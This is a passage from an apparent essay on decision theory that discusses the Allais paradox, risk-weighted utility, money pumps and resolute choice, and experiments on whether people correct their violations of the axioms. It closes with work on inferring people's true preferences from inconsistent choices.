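which means that d must be greater than 10 − 11v. The condition for choosing B2 is still that v is below 10/11. If v is 0.9, d only has to exceed 0.1, which is modest. If v is 0.8, it has to exceed 1.2. She would then have to dread the regret more than she values the whole difference between nothing and $5 million. So this explanation is plausible for someone who thinks that the first million matters much more than the next four, and much less so for others.

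It also depends on what she regrets. If she holds B2 and the organisers announce that ticket 1 was drawn, she knows that A2 would have paid her $1 million. If she minds this as much as losing with B1, then −d applies to ticket 1 in both choices. Choosing A1 then requires 0.11v to be above 0.10 − 0.01d, and choosing B2 requires it to be below, so the contradiction returns. To avoid it, she has to mind refusing a certain million more than refusing a gamble that would have paid a million. Keeping the ticket number secret would help, because 89 of the 90 tickets that lose with B2 also lose with A2, and she could tell herself that her choice probably made no difference.

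Nor does regret about refusing a certain prize explain every example. At the Paris conference, the economist Georges Morlat presented choices in which nothing is certain:

| Gamble | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, cautious | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| First choice, bold | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second choice, cautious | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
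| Second choice, bold | 50% | – | – | 50% |

In each choice, the bold gamble adds one percentage point to the risk of death and replaces 2,000 francs with a million. According to Morlat, many reasonable people choose the cautious gamble in the first choice and the bold one in the second. They violate independence, as in the Allais paradox, but they never refuse a safe option.

The more freely people may redescribe outcomes, the less the axioms rule out, and if any difference between outcomes counts, every behaviour fits some utility function. Savage recognised this danger and imagined a pilot who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing. The pilot's behaviour fits the theory well enough if he needs to convince colleagues of his courage, but the explanation is less convincing if we say that he needs to prove it to himself. Savage thought there was no firm rule for when such reinterpretation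 goes too far.

The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, a limit Gustafsson also uses. If it is rational to be more bothered by getting nothing when one has refused a certain million, the outcomes are different and the Allais choices need not violate independence. Otherwise, the outcomes are the same and at least one of the choices is a mistake.

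Under this rule, we have to decide whether someone's regret is reasonable before we can call her irrational for violating the axiom. People who disagree about the Allais paradox are likely to disagree about her regret too.

Treating "nothing after refusing a certain million" as an outcome also creates a technical problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every possible mixture of the outcomes, so the person must be able to compare lotteries that include this outcome even when nobody has offered her a certain million. Such lotteries cannot exist, so it's unclear what her preferences about them would mean.

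### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices without redescribing the outcomes. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that people may decide how much they care about the worst that might happen, as well as how much they value each outcome and how likely they think it is. On her view, two people with the same utilities and probabilities can rationally make different choices.

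The risk-weighted value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's weights are lower than the probabilities. If her weights are r(p) = p², for example, she counts a 50% chance of an improvement as a quarter of that improvement.

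With these weights, the four gambles have the following values:

- A1: v
- B1: 0.99² × v + 0.10² × (1 − v) = 0.9701v + 0.01
- A2: 0.11² × v = 0.0121v
- B2: 0.10² × 1 = 0.01

She chooses A1 if 0.0299v > 0.01, that is, if v is above about 0.334. She chooses B2 if 0.0121v < 0.01, that is, if v is below about 0.826. She makes both choices for any v between these numbers. If v is 0.6, for example, A1 is worth 0.6 and B1 about 0.592, while A2 is worth about 0.007 and B2 0.01.

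Squaring the probabilities makes a small loss of probability matter more near certainty. Going from a 100% to a 99% chance of at least $1 million lowers the weight by 0.0199, but going from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021. This matches how people tend to explain their choices, and unlike the appeal to regret, it doesn't require any special feelings about having turned down $1 million.

The theory also suggests a repair for anyone who decides that she shouldn't weight probabilities this way, which is to keep her utilities and replace r(p) with p. If v is 0.6, B1 then has an expected utility of 0.634 against A1's 0.6, and B2 has 0.10 against A2's 0.066. She should therefore keep B2 and switch from A1 to B1, which is the opposite of what Savage did. This holds for every v that allows both choices, since all such values are below 10/11. So whether A1 or B2 is the mistake depends on what caused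 the conflict, and if the cause was her cautious weighting, the mistake is A1.

An obvious objection is that the theory denies the principle Savage found compelling. In Buchak's theory, what tickets 12 to 100 pay affects which gamble is better on tickets 1 to 11, even though both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. Buchak would reply that a person who cares about the worst that might happen has to look at the gamble as a whole, because whether a prize raises the minimum depends on what the other tickets pay.

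A more troubling objection begins from a remark of Savage's, that a cash prize is itself much like a lottery ticket, because nobody knows how life will go after winning it. Suppose all that matters to someone is whether her life goes well, and money only changes the probability of this. Every gamble then has just two final outcomes. Since r rises with p, she always prefers whichever gamble gives the higher total probability of a good life. Let this probability be q₀ with no prize, q₁ with $1 million and q₅ with $5 million. She chooses A1 over B1 only if

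0.11q₁ > 0.10q₅ + 0.01q₀,

and B2 over A2 only if the opposite holds. The weights have dropped out, and with them the theory's explanation of the Allais choices.

The example is extreme, since real lives can turn out in more than two ways, but it shows that what the theory implies depends on where we stop describing the consequences. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have raised this problem for Buchak's theory. If the theory applies to whole lives, it may not justify the Allais choices, and if it applies to cash prizes, Buchak needs a reason to stop there. The objection weakens one of the best arguments that the choices are rational, though it does not show that they are irrational.

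### Exploiting the conflict

If a person keeps both choices, a trader may be able to take money from her. Suppose the organisers first announce whether the winning ticket is one of tickets 12 to 100. If it isn't, they later announce which of tickets 1 to 11 has won. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a two-stage version of the Allais choices to argue that the choices conflict.

Suppose that, like Savage, the person would prefer $1 million to L if she had to choose between them, and that she starts with A2:

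1. The trader offers to exchange A2 for B2 for a small fee. She prefers B2, so she pays.
2. If the ticket is between 12 and 100, she wins nothing and has lost the fee.
3. If the ticket is between 1 and 11, B2 has become L. The trader offers her $1 million in exchange for L and another small fee, and she pays again.

She ends up with what A2 would have given her, minus one or two fees. Whichever ticket wins, she would have done better to refuse both offers.

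If she prefers L to $1 million instead, the trader can use her other choice. She starts with B1 and pays to exchange it for A1. If the ticket is between 1 and 11, she pays again to exchange $1 million for L, and ends up with B1 minus the fees. If she is indifferent between $1 million and L, the trader can get her to make the last exchange by offering a bonus smaller than the first fee. The trader can therefore exploit one of her two choices as long as she can compare $1 million with L.

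As with the money pump against cyclic preferences, she might avoid the loss by looking ahead. If she prefers $1 million to L, she can predict that she would exchange L for $1 million. Paying for B2 would then leave her with A2, minus the fees, so she refuses the first offer.

But foresight gives the trader another opportunity. Suppose she will win nothing on tickets 12 to 100, and on tickets 1 to 11 she can choose between $1 million and L for free. She expects to choose $1 million, so her prospects are the same as A2. The trader offers to remove the $1 million from her later choice for a small fee, which would make her prospects the same as B2. She prefers B2 to A2 by more than the fee, so she pays to lose an option. Yet she could have had B2 for free by planning to choose L and then choosing it.

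### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that she should do that. On his account of resolute choice, a person picks the plan she likes best at the start and carries it out, even if she would have chosen differently later without a plan. If she plans to get B2, she takes L when the ticket turns out to be between 1 and 11. She then doesn't need to pay the trader for a commitment, because she can make it herself.

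Critics ask why a resolute chooser should stick to her plan once she learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11. She can have $1 million, which she would prefer to L if she were first offered the choice now, and she no longer risks winning nothing on tickets 12 to 100. By sticking to the plan, she violates Decision-Tree Separability, the premise from the pump against cycles that what is rational at any point depends only on what one can still get from there.

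Resolute choice is also more demanding than Thornley's policy for agents with gaps in their preferences. His policy asks the woman with the wedding album to refuse an egg minus a dollar, which she does not prefer to the album anyway. The resolute chooser must turn down $1 million for a gamble she would otherwise like less. McClennen can reply that having made a plan gives her a reason to prefer L now, and that people who can follow their plans avoid the fees that others pay. This is a good argument for becoming someone who keeps to plans, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to take L at the moment of choice, when she would lose nothing by breaking the plan.

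### Risks that a person has already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that her preference between $1 million and L stays the same after the first announcement. She has just borne an 89% chance of winning nothing, and that risk can still affect what she wants. She should therefore judge her options together with what would have happened on the other tickets. Combined with winning nothing on those tickets, L on tickets 1 to 11 is B2, and $1 million on tickets 1 to 11 is A2. Since she prefers B2 to A2, she still prefers L and has no reason to pay the trader to exchange it for $1 million.

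This differs from resolute choice because she does not have to resist temptation. She follows her preferences at every point, but those preferences depend on risks that did not come true. If tickets 12 to 100 had offered $1 million instead of nothing, the same reasoning would lead her to take the certain $1 million on tickets 1 to 11, since that completes A1.

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat that she cannot divide between her two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she prefers a coin toss to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. She can reasonably answer that he has already had his chance. The first toss makes a difference, even though she could still toss again.

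The example shows that past risks can matter, but it may not help with the Allais choices. The mother cares about fairness, and giving someone a treat after a fair toss is plausibly a different outcome from giving it without one. By Broome's rule, we could build the difference into the outcomes and keep expected utility. The person with L has no comparable duty to the losing tickets. To defend her, we have to hold that a risk of winning nothing still matters after it has passed, even if it was unfair to no one and left no regret.

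Allais had made a similar reply in Paris. The economist Paul Samuelson argued there that if two compound lotteries share a component, that component cannot affect which lottery is better, because only one branch will come true. According to Mongin, Allais answered that Samuelson was considering the choice after part of the uncertainty had been resolved, and so left out how the chances complement each other beforehand. Mongin sees this as an early form of Machina's argument, although Allais did not develop it.

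In practice, it's hard to know how far back a person should look under Machina's proposal. Everyone has survived illnesses, near-accidents on the road and many other risks. If all of them count, a person would need to reconstruct much of her past to decide between two gambles. If only the recent ones count, we need a rule for where to begin, and the starting point can change her choice. Suppose she wakes up and can have either $1 million or L, but cannot remember what tickets 12 to 100 would have paid. On Machina's proposal, she should take L if they would have paid nothing and the $1 million if they would have paid $1 million. Someone who follows Savage's axioms could choose without knowing what those tickets would have paid.

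## Whether people accept the repair when shown the conflict

After reconsidering his Allais choices, Savage decided that one of them was a mistake, while Allais thought that a reasonable person could stand by both. Researchers have since shown other people the conflicts in their choices and let them choose again. Many people revise their choices, but more readily for some axioms than for others. Researchers disagree about how to interpret those who leave the conflict unresolved.

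### How common the Allais pattern is

People choose in Allais's pattern less reliably than its fame suggests. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) collects 81 experiments from 29 studies and calls the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The pattern is likely to appear when the prizes are large but hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see each lottery as a plain list of prizes and probabilities. It is likely to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the best and worst outcomes. People then tend to gamble in the first choice and play safe in the second, which violates independence just as much.

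If people show the pattern only because the prizes are hypothetical, they might drop it when they could really win a large sum. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Real is Hypothetical?* with 955 students in Nairobi. They kept Allais's probabilities and used prizes of either 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings or 10,000 and 50,000. The median student's income was 10,000 shillings a month, so the largest prize was worth about five months' income.

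Some students made both choices with hypothetical prizes. Those who played for real money made only one choice, because paying for one of two choices at random would have made the safe option uncertain.

| Prizes | Played safe in the first choice | Played safe in the second choice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
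| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

No student who played for real money made both choices, so Gneezy and colleagues could not see whether any one student violated expected utility. But a smaller share played safe in the second choice than in the first, and the difference is the minimum share who would play safe in the first and gamble in the second, which is Allais's pattern. Apart from sampling error, at least 24% had this pattern at high stakes. At low stakes, at most 15% can have had it, because only 15% played safe in the first choice. Raising the stakes a hundredfold therefore made these violations more common, as Allais had expected.

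Among the students who made both choices with high hypothetical prizes, 38% showed Allais's pattern, 7.5% showed the reverse, and the rest chose consistently. An adviser who enforced independence would have to correct a large minority of people, and more of them when the stakes are high.

### Hearing the arguments

The most direct way to find out whether people accept the repair is to give them the argument for it. In 1968 the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon did this with business executives, who made some choices, read arguments for and against several axioms, and then discussed them with him for about half an hour. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most of the executives' choices fitted the axioms either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have steered the executives without meaning to.

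The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the discussion with written arguments in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a hypothetical version of the Allais choices, showed each person an argument for the choices they had not made, and let them choose again. Few people changed their minds, and violating the independence axiom remained the most common response. In a second study, people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as stronger, yet most of them chose in line with expected utility in the Allais problem.

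Hypothetical choices by 29 people are weak evidence, so researchers at the University of Osnabrück in Germany repeated the test with 147 people and real payments, and published the results in 2024. They showed the lotteries as numbered tickets, much as Savage had. Participants who violated the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument, and those who respected it read Allais's.

Before reading the arguments, 60 people (41%) violated the principle, split about evenly between Allais's pattern and the reverse. Afterwards 61 did, but 50 chose in Allais's pattern and 11 in the reverse. The total barely changed because 32 of the 60 people who read Savage's argument switched to choices that respect the principle, while 31 of the 87 who read Allais's switched to his pattern.

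Neither Allais's argument nor Savage's was clearly more persuasive in the Osnabrück study. The researchers conclude that Allais's was, because 31 people adopted his pattern and only 16 gave it up for consistent choices. But all 87 people who read his argument could have adopted the pattern, while at most 42 started with it and could have given it up. So 36% of those who could adopt the pattern did, compared with at least 38% of those who could give it up. Savage's argument worked better against the reverse pattern, which hardly anyone defends. At least 59% of the people who began with that pattern switched to consistent choices.

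People may have switched just to go along with whoever wrote the argument, but an earlier experiment by one of the researchers suggests that each argument does persuade some people. In that experiment, people were no more likely to switch after reading one argument than after reading both. An adviser who presents Savage's case can expect about half of her inconsistent clients to accept the repair, but presenting Allais's could lead a third of her consistent clients to violate the principle.

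The same researchers published a further study in 2025. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) cite both studies as strong evidence that people still violate independence after hearing the case for the axiom.

### Choosing the axiom in advance

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, confronted people with their own principles instead of an expert's argument. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

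1. Each person saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries, and decided whether each rule should choose for her or whether she would rather choose herself. If she picked transitivity, for example, and chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her.
2. She chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected lotteries on which people often violate the axioms.
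3. Whenever her choices broke a rule she had picked, she saw the rule and the choices side by side. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine her payment, so she had a reason to take each one seriously.

People picked independence as often as transitivity (83% each). But people who picked an axiom were no less likely to violate it than people who didn't. Three-quarters of those who picked independence broke it at least once, for a total of 96 violations. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 34% of these violations, dropped the axiom in 16%, and changed neither in 47%.

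To check whether people simply like following rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C is given C over A. People picked these opposite rules only about 10% of the time. Those who picked them were later given the same chance to revise, which provides a comparison.

The experiment covered four other axioms. Irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks one lottery from three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. Consistency requires a person to give the same answer when a question is repeated. Dominance requires a person to choose a lottery that offers better chances of winning more. Branch independence, the part of independence that the Allais choices violate, requires a person's choice between two lotteries to stay the same when a part they share is replaced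 in both.

| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Dropped the axiom | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 14% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 43% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 25% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 24% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 44% |

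Nielsen and Rehbeck pool their results for the six axioms and conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. The results for individual axioms support this much better for some axioms than for others. For independence, the difference between 34% and 24% could easily be chance. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence part online with 500 people, the difference disappeared. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well.

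Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom, allowing for some people contributing many more violations than others. For only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, they found convincing evidence that people treat violations as mistakes. The data are too sparse to settle the question for consistency and branch independence, with only seven and eight violations of the opposite rules.

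They also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. On average, people who had picked the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for people who had picked and broken its opposite. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. Online participants may have paid less attention, since 51% picked the absurd rule.

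Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method favours the axioms. A rule about coloured circles looks simple and logical, and nothing in the picture reminds people why they might want to break it. The absurd rules don't give such a reason either, and may make the axioms look better by contrast. In the Osnabrück experiment, people who read Savage's argument had two actual lotteries in front of them, so they could still find their original choices appealing.

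### Rejecting an axiom or misunderstanding it

Bayle and colleagues give two explanations of why people do not correct violations of independence, which are difficult to reconcile. One is that people reject the axiom. The other is that independence involves mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about, so people may not see that they have violated it even when someone points it out.

The results for dominance favour the second explanation. 90% of people picked dominance, more than any other axiom, and few would knowingly accept worse odds for nothing in return. Yet people changed their choices to fit it in only 29% of violations, the lowest share in the table. A low revision rate is therefore poor evidence that people reject an axiom.

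But confusion does not seem to fully explain why people violate independence. In the online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave people a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped it. If people kept their violations only out of confusion, the better reasoners should have sided with the axiom more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into this correlation, but it does not suggest that clearer thinking leads people to accept independence.

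Benjamin and colleagues tried to reduce confusion by breaking independence into simpler principles. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Each principle implies that a student should make the same choice when the same decision is presented in two ways. For example, she might see an investment as two coin tosses in a row, and then as a single lottery with the same final probabilities. When her answers differed, she saw both versions together and decided whether it made sense to choose differently.

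Of these students, 237 returned a few weeks later for a second session. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. On the principle about coin tosses, the rate fell from 26.1% to 8.9%. This suggests that many people accept most of what independence requires when they can take it in small steps. However, someone can accept each step and still resist the conclusion, and the researchers did not ask the students whether they accepted independence as a whole.

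The students did not come to accept one of the principles, which requires that a later choice between investments should not depend on whether one has earlier turned down a safe one. The rate of inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. People often defend the Allais choices by appealing to regret about refusing a sure thing, but after refusing the safe investment, about as many students became bolder as became more cautious.

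Some students may have revised their choices to please the researchers. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked them to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs, so they were not changing their answers just because someone asked. But a student who believed that the researchers wanted consistency would also have left the consistent pairs alone, so the check does not rule out pressure to please them. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording may have added to this pressure, because it told students that they had chosen one way in one question "but" another way in the other.

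### Counting the people who never wanted the axiom

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had picked the axiom in advance. Their results on revision therefore leave out people who declined the independence axiom, violated it and would have stood by their choices. The Osnabrück researchers objected to this in their 2025 paper. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, then redesigned the experiment to let everyone review all their choices, whether or not they had picked the axiom or violated it.

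Herweg and colleagues also left out the absurd rules, and fewer of their subjects picked the axioms. Among their 237 subjects in Bonn, 68% picked transitivity, compared with 83% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and 40% picked branch independence, compared with 82%. Herweg and colleagues also explained the axioms somewhat differently, so the missing rules may not account for the whole difference.

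They chose lotteries that give people a reason to violate the axioms. In one of their tests of transitivity, a single random draw determines what all three lotteries pay:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Middle | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Safe | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out might choose the middle lottery over the bold one, because the bold one could leave her with €5 when she could have had €14. She might also choose the safe lottery over the middle one, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and the bold lottery over the safe one, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24, which completes a cycle. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 21 of 100 people chose in the same cycle.

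Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up endorsing the axiom and changes her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ends up rejecting the axiom and still violates it. They leave other combinations unclassified, such as endorsing the axiom while continuing to violate it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Of the nearly half of subjects they could classify, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake, and 52% intentionally violated at least one.

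The results depend heavily on whether one includes people who declined the axiom at the start:

| Axiom | Intentional share of classified violations, everyone | Intentional share, only those who first picked the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 62.5% |

Leaving these people out makes violations look more like mistakes, as the Osnabrück researchers had argued. But including them biases the result the other way, because the classification of people who leave their choices unchanged depends on whether they picked the axiom at the start. If a woman declines transitivity because she likes to make her own decisions, then chooses in a cycle and is too bored to review her choices, she counts as an intentional violator. If she had picked the axiom and been just as bored, her violation would have gone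 unclassified, because it would count as a mistake only if she went back and changed her choices.

Declining a rule is also weak evidence of rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that in their version of the experiment, someone who expects her choices to fit the rule anyway gains little by picking it. In about 70% of the intentional violations in Bonn, people had declined the axiom at the start and never changed their minds. Some of them surely meant to reject it, but others may have left their answers unchanged because they were tired. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last.

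Herweg and colleagues also showed the lotteries to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes and probabilities. This format hides which prizes go together, which removes the reason for regret. Even so, 83% of the transitivity violations they could classify were intentional. Regret therefore can't explain most of these cycles, and it is unclear why people kept them. In the same format, the better lottery in the dominance questions was easy to spot, and nobody violated dominance.

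### Cycles and independence compared

People seem more willing to give up cycles than violations of independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants changed their choices in 66% of transitivity violations and 34% of independence violations. Participants in Bonn stood by their violations of branch independence more often than by their cycles, whether or not one counts those who declined the axiom. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study resolved 72.9% of their cycles and 46.0% of their other inconsistencies. In 1969, Tversky found that students often chose in cycles but endorsed transitivity when he pointed out the cycles.

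Each of these comparisons has a weakness. As Bayle and colleagues point out, two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three transitivity questions contained one lottery that was clearly the best, so the few people who violated transitivity there had probably made a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues asked students with cyclic choices to rank the options, so the only way to keep the cycle was to tick a box refusing to rank them. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries likely to produce cyclic choices. The comparison has the same result in all three experiments, so that result is probably not due to the particular lotteries or wording.

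Support for removing cycles still has limits. In the Bonn experiment as a whole, most of the cycles the researchers could classify were intentional. When Benjamin and colleagues described a game-show winner with cyclic preferences among three prizes, more than half of their students said they could imagine feeling the same way.

Some cycles may also come from gaps in people's preferences. When students refused to rank the options in a cycle, 46% said they did not know which they preferred, and only 15% said the options were equally good. Like the woman with her egg and her album, they may have had no preference to correct.

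These experiments suggest several conditions that a revision should meet before we take it as evidence that people endorse an axiom:

- They could just as easily have dropped the axiom or left the conflict alone.
- They understood the conflict, and had seen a reason to violate the axiom as well as a reason to follow it.
- They revise towards the axiom more often than towards a rule that nobody should want.
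- The researchers also count people who did not accept the axiom in advance.
- The revision lasts.

No experiment so far meets all of them, and researchers have paid the least attention to the last. Benjamin and colleagues' two sessions offer some evidence on it. The average number of cycles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, but rose back to 0.8 when the students returned a few weeks later. Most of them faced different sums of money the second time, so they may not have gone back on their earlier revisions, but they had not learned to avoid cycles. Their revised choices agreed across the two sessions 72% of the time, only slightly more than the 68% for their initial choices.

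When the students revised an inconsistency other than a cycle, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, and another 38% said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted.

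## Whether any repair expresses the agent's own preferences

A student who says she made a mistake the first time implies that she already had a preference and failed to act on it, while one who says that answering the questions changed what she wanted implies that her coherent preference is new. If people's mistakes hide coherent preferences, the right repair uncovers those preferences. Otherwise, something else has to make one coherent ranking better than others that fit equally well.

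### Hidden preferences behind the mistakes

Many behavioural economists assume that people have coherent preferences but sometimes fail to act on them because of a lack of information or lapses in attention, reasoning or self-control. On this view, an adviser who wants to help someone should work out what she would have chosen without these problems. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification. They argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, for which they see no psychological basis.

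Purification makes sense when there is an independent standard for mistakes. Some energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, however, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having owned a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

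Infante and colleagues' main argument is that a person's choices may stay inconsistent even without limits on his intelligence, memory, information and self-control. In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. His real preference is supposed to be the one he would have without those limits. This idealized Joe, called the SuperReasoner, knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, in which case his intelligence won't give him a preference. He still has Joe's feelings, so he feels drawn to whichever food is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it.

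If a rational agent must have complete preferences, SuperReasoner would have to invent the missing one, as Infante and colleagues point out. We couldn't know which preference he would invent, or claim that Joe already had it. This argument doesn't prove that hidden preferences never exist, but it means the adviser has to show that they exist in a particular case.

Han Bleichrodt, José-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose a statistical form of purification. Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risky treatments conflict. The doctor fits a model in which the patient may give too much weight to some probabilities and more weight to losses than to equal gains. The doctor removes these two distortions, keeps the fitted utilities, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

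In the Allais choices, such a model would attribute the conflict to how people weight probabilities, as Buchak's theory does. Infante and colleagues ask where the error is. Someone who has just read that she has a 1% chance of winning nothing would give the right figure if asked. She chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with false beliefs about the probabilities, but it doesn't follow that she reasoned that way.

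Evidence from outside the choices could help, but the available methods give conflicting results. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three of them in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They studied the common ratio effect, a close relative of the Allais paradox. In this effect, people prefer a safer prize to a larger one but switch when the chance of winning each falls by the same proportion.

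- Checking whether people misunderstood the options did not attribute the effect to error.
- Asking people how confident they were in their choices attributed the absence of the effect to error, because people who chose consistently were the less confident ones.
- Looking for the same pattern in similar tasks without risk, where one answer is objectively best, did attribute the effect to error.

The last result is the best evidence for purification, but it shrank sharply when Bernheim and colleagues counted only people who understood that the comparison tasks involved no risk. However, the check for misunderstandings missed many errors in the tasks with a right answer. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which violations of independence are mistakes.

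### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

Better data on what people do would not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function and a planner. The reward function records how good each action is for her in each situation. The planner, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and wants to infer the reward function.

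"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. This planner is absurd, but nothing the person does could rule it out.

Suppose someone always picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Her choices fit all of these descriptions:

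- She ranks the options x, y, z and makes a mistake between x and z.
- She ranks them y, z, x and makes a mistake between x and y.
- She ranks them z, x, y and makes a mistake between y and z.
- She ranks them z, y, x and always picks the worse option, except between x and z.

All four descriptions predict the same choices, however long we watch her. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with science, where we can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. Here the choice matters, because someone who wanted to give her the best option would give her x, y or z depending on which description is true.

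The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest description, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any full description of a person's rewards and planner lets us calculate her behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
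2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for her behaviour into a useless description of her wants. For example, she wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or she wants to do exactly what she does.
3. These useless descriptions are therefore about as simple as any description can be.
4. A sensible description must specify her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what she would pay for chocolate. It is probably longer.
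5. Even if we found the sensible description, we could reverse all her rewards and have her planner pursue the opposite of its rewards. The result predicts the same behaviour and is almost as short.

The argument requires a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen description short. The fourth step is a conjecture, which they support by citing many failed attempts to find a simple theory of human irrationality. The fifth step alone is enough to defeat the remedy, because it means simplicity can't even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

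In practice, people often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Repair by the smallest change relies on one such assumption, that mistakes are rare. This assumption eliminates the last of the four descriptions above, in which the person errs in two of her three choices, but leaves the other three.

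If we ask the agent what she prefers, we still have to assume that her answers, which are also behaviour, are more reliable than her choices. That is often reasonable, though in surveys people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Keeping only what is uncontested

If we can't tell which preferences are mistakes, we could keep only those that nothing else in the agent's preferences contradicts. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, develops a rule of this kind for agents who have compared every pair of options. In the transitive core, x ranks at least as high as y if, for every option z:

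- if z ≽ x, then z ≽ y
- if y ≽ z, then x ≽ z

In other words, everything at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y, and x must be at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. The resulting ranking is always transitive but may have gaps. Nishimura proves that, with more than three options, only this rule satisfies six conditions:

- It ranks x at least as high as y only if the agent does.
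- It keeps every preference that is not part of a cycle.
- Renaming the options makes no difference.
- Reversing all of the agent's preferences reverses the result.
- A ranking of two options that survives in a large set also survives in any smaller set that contains them.
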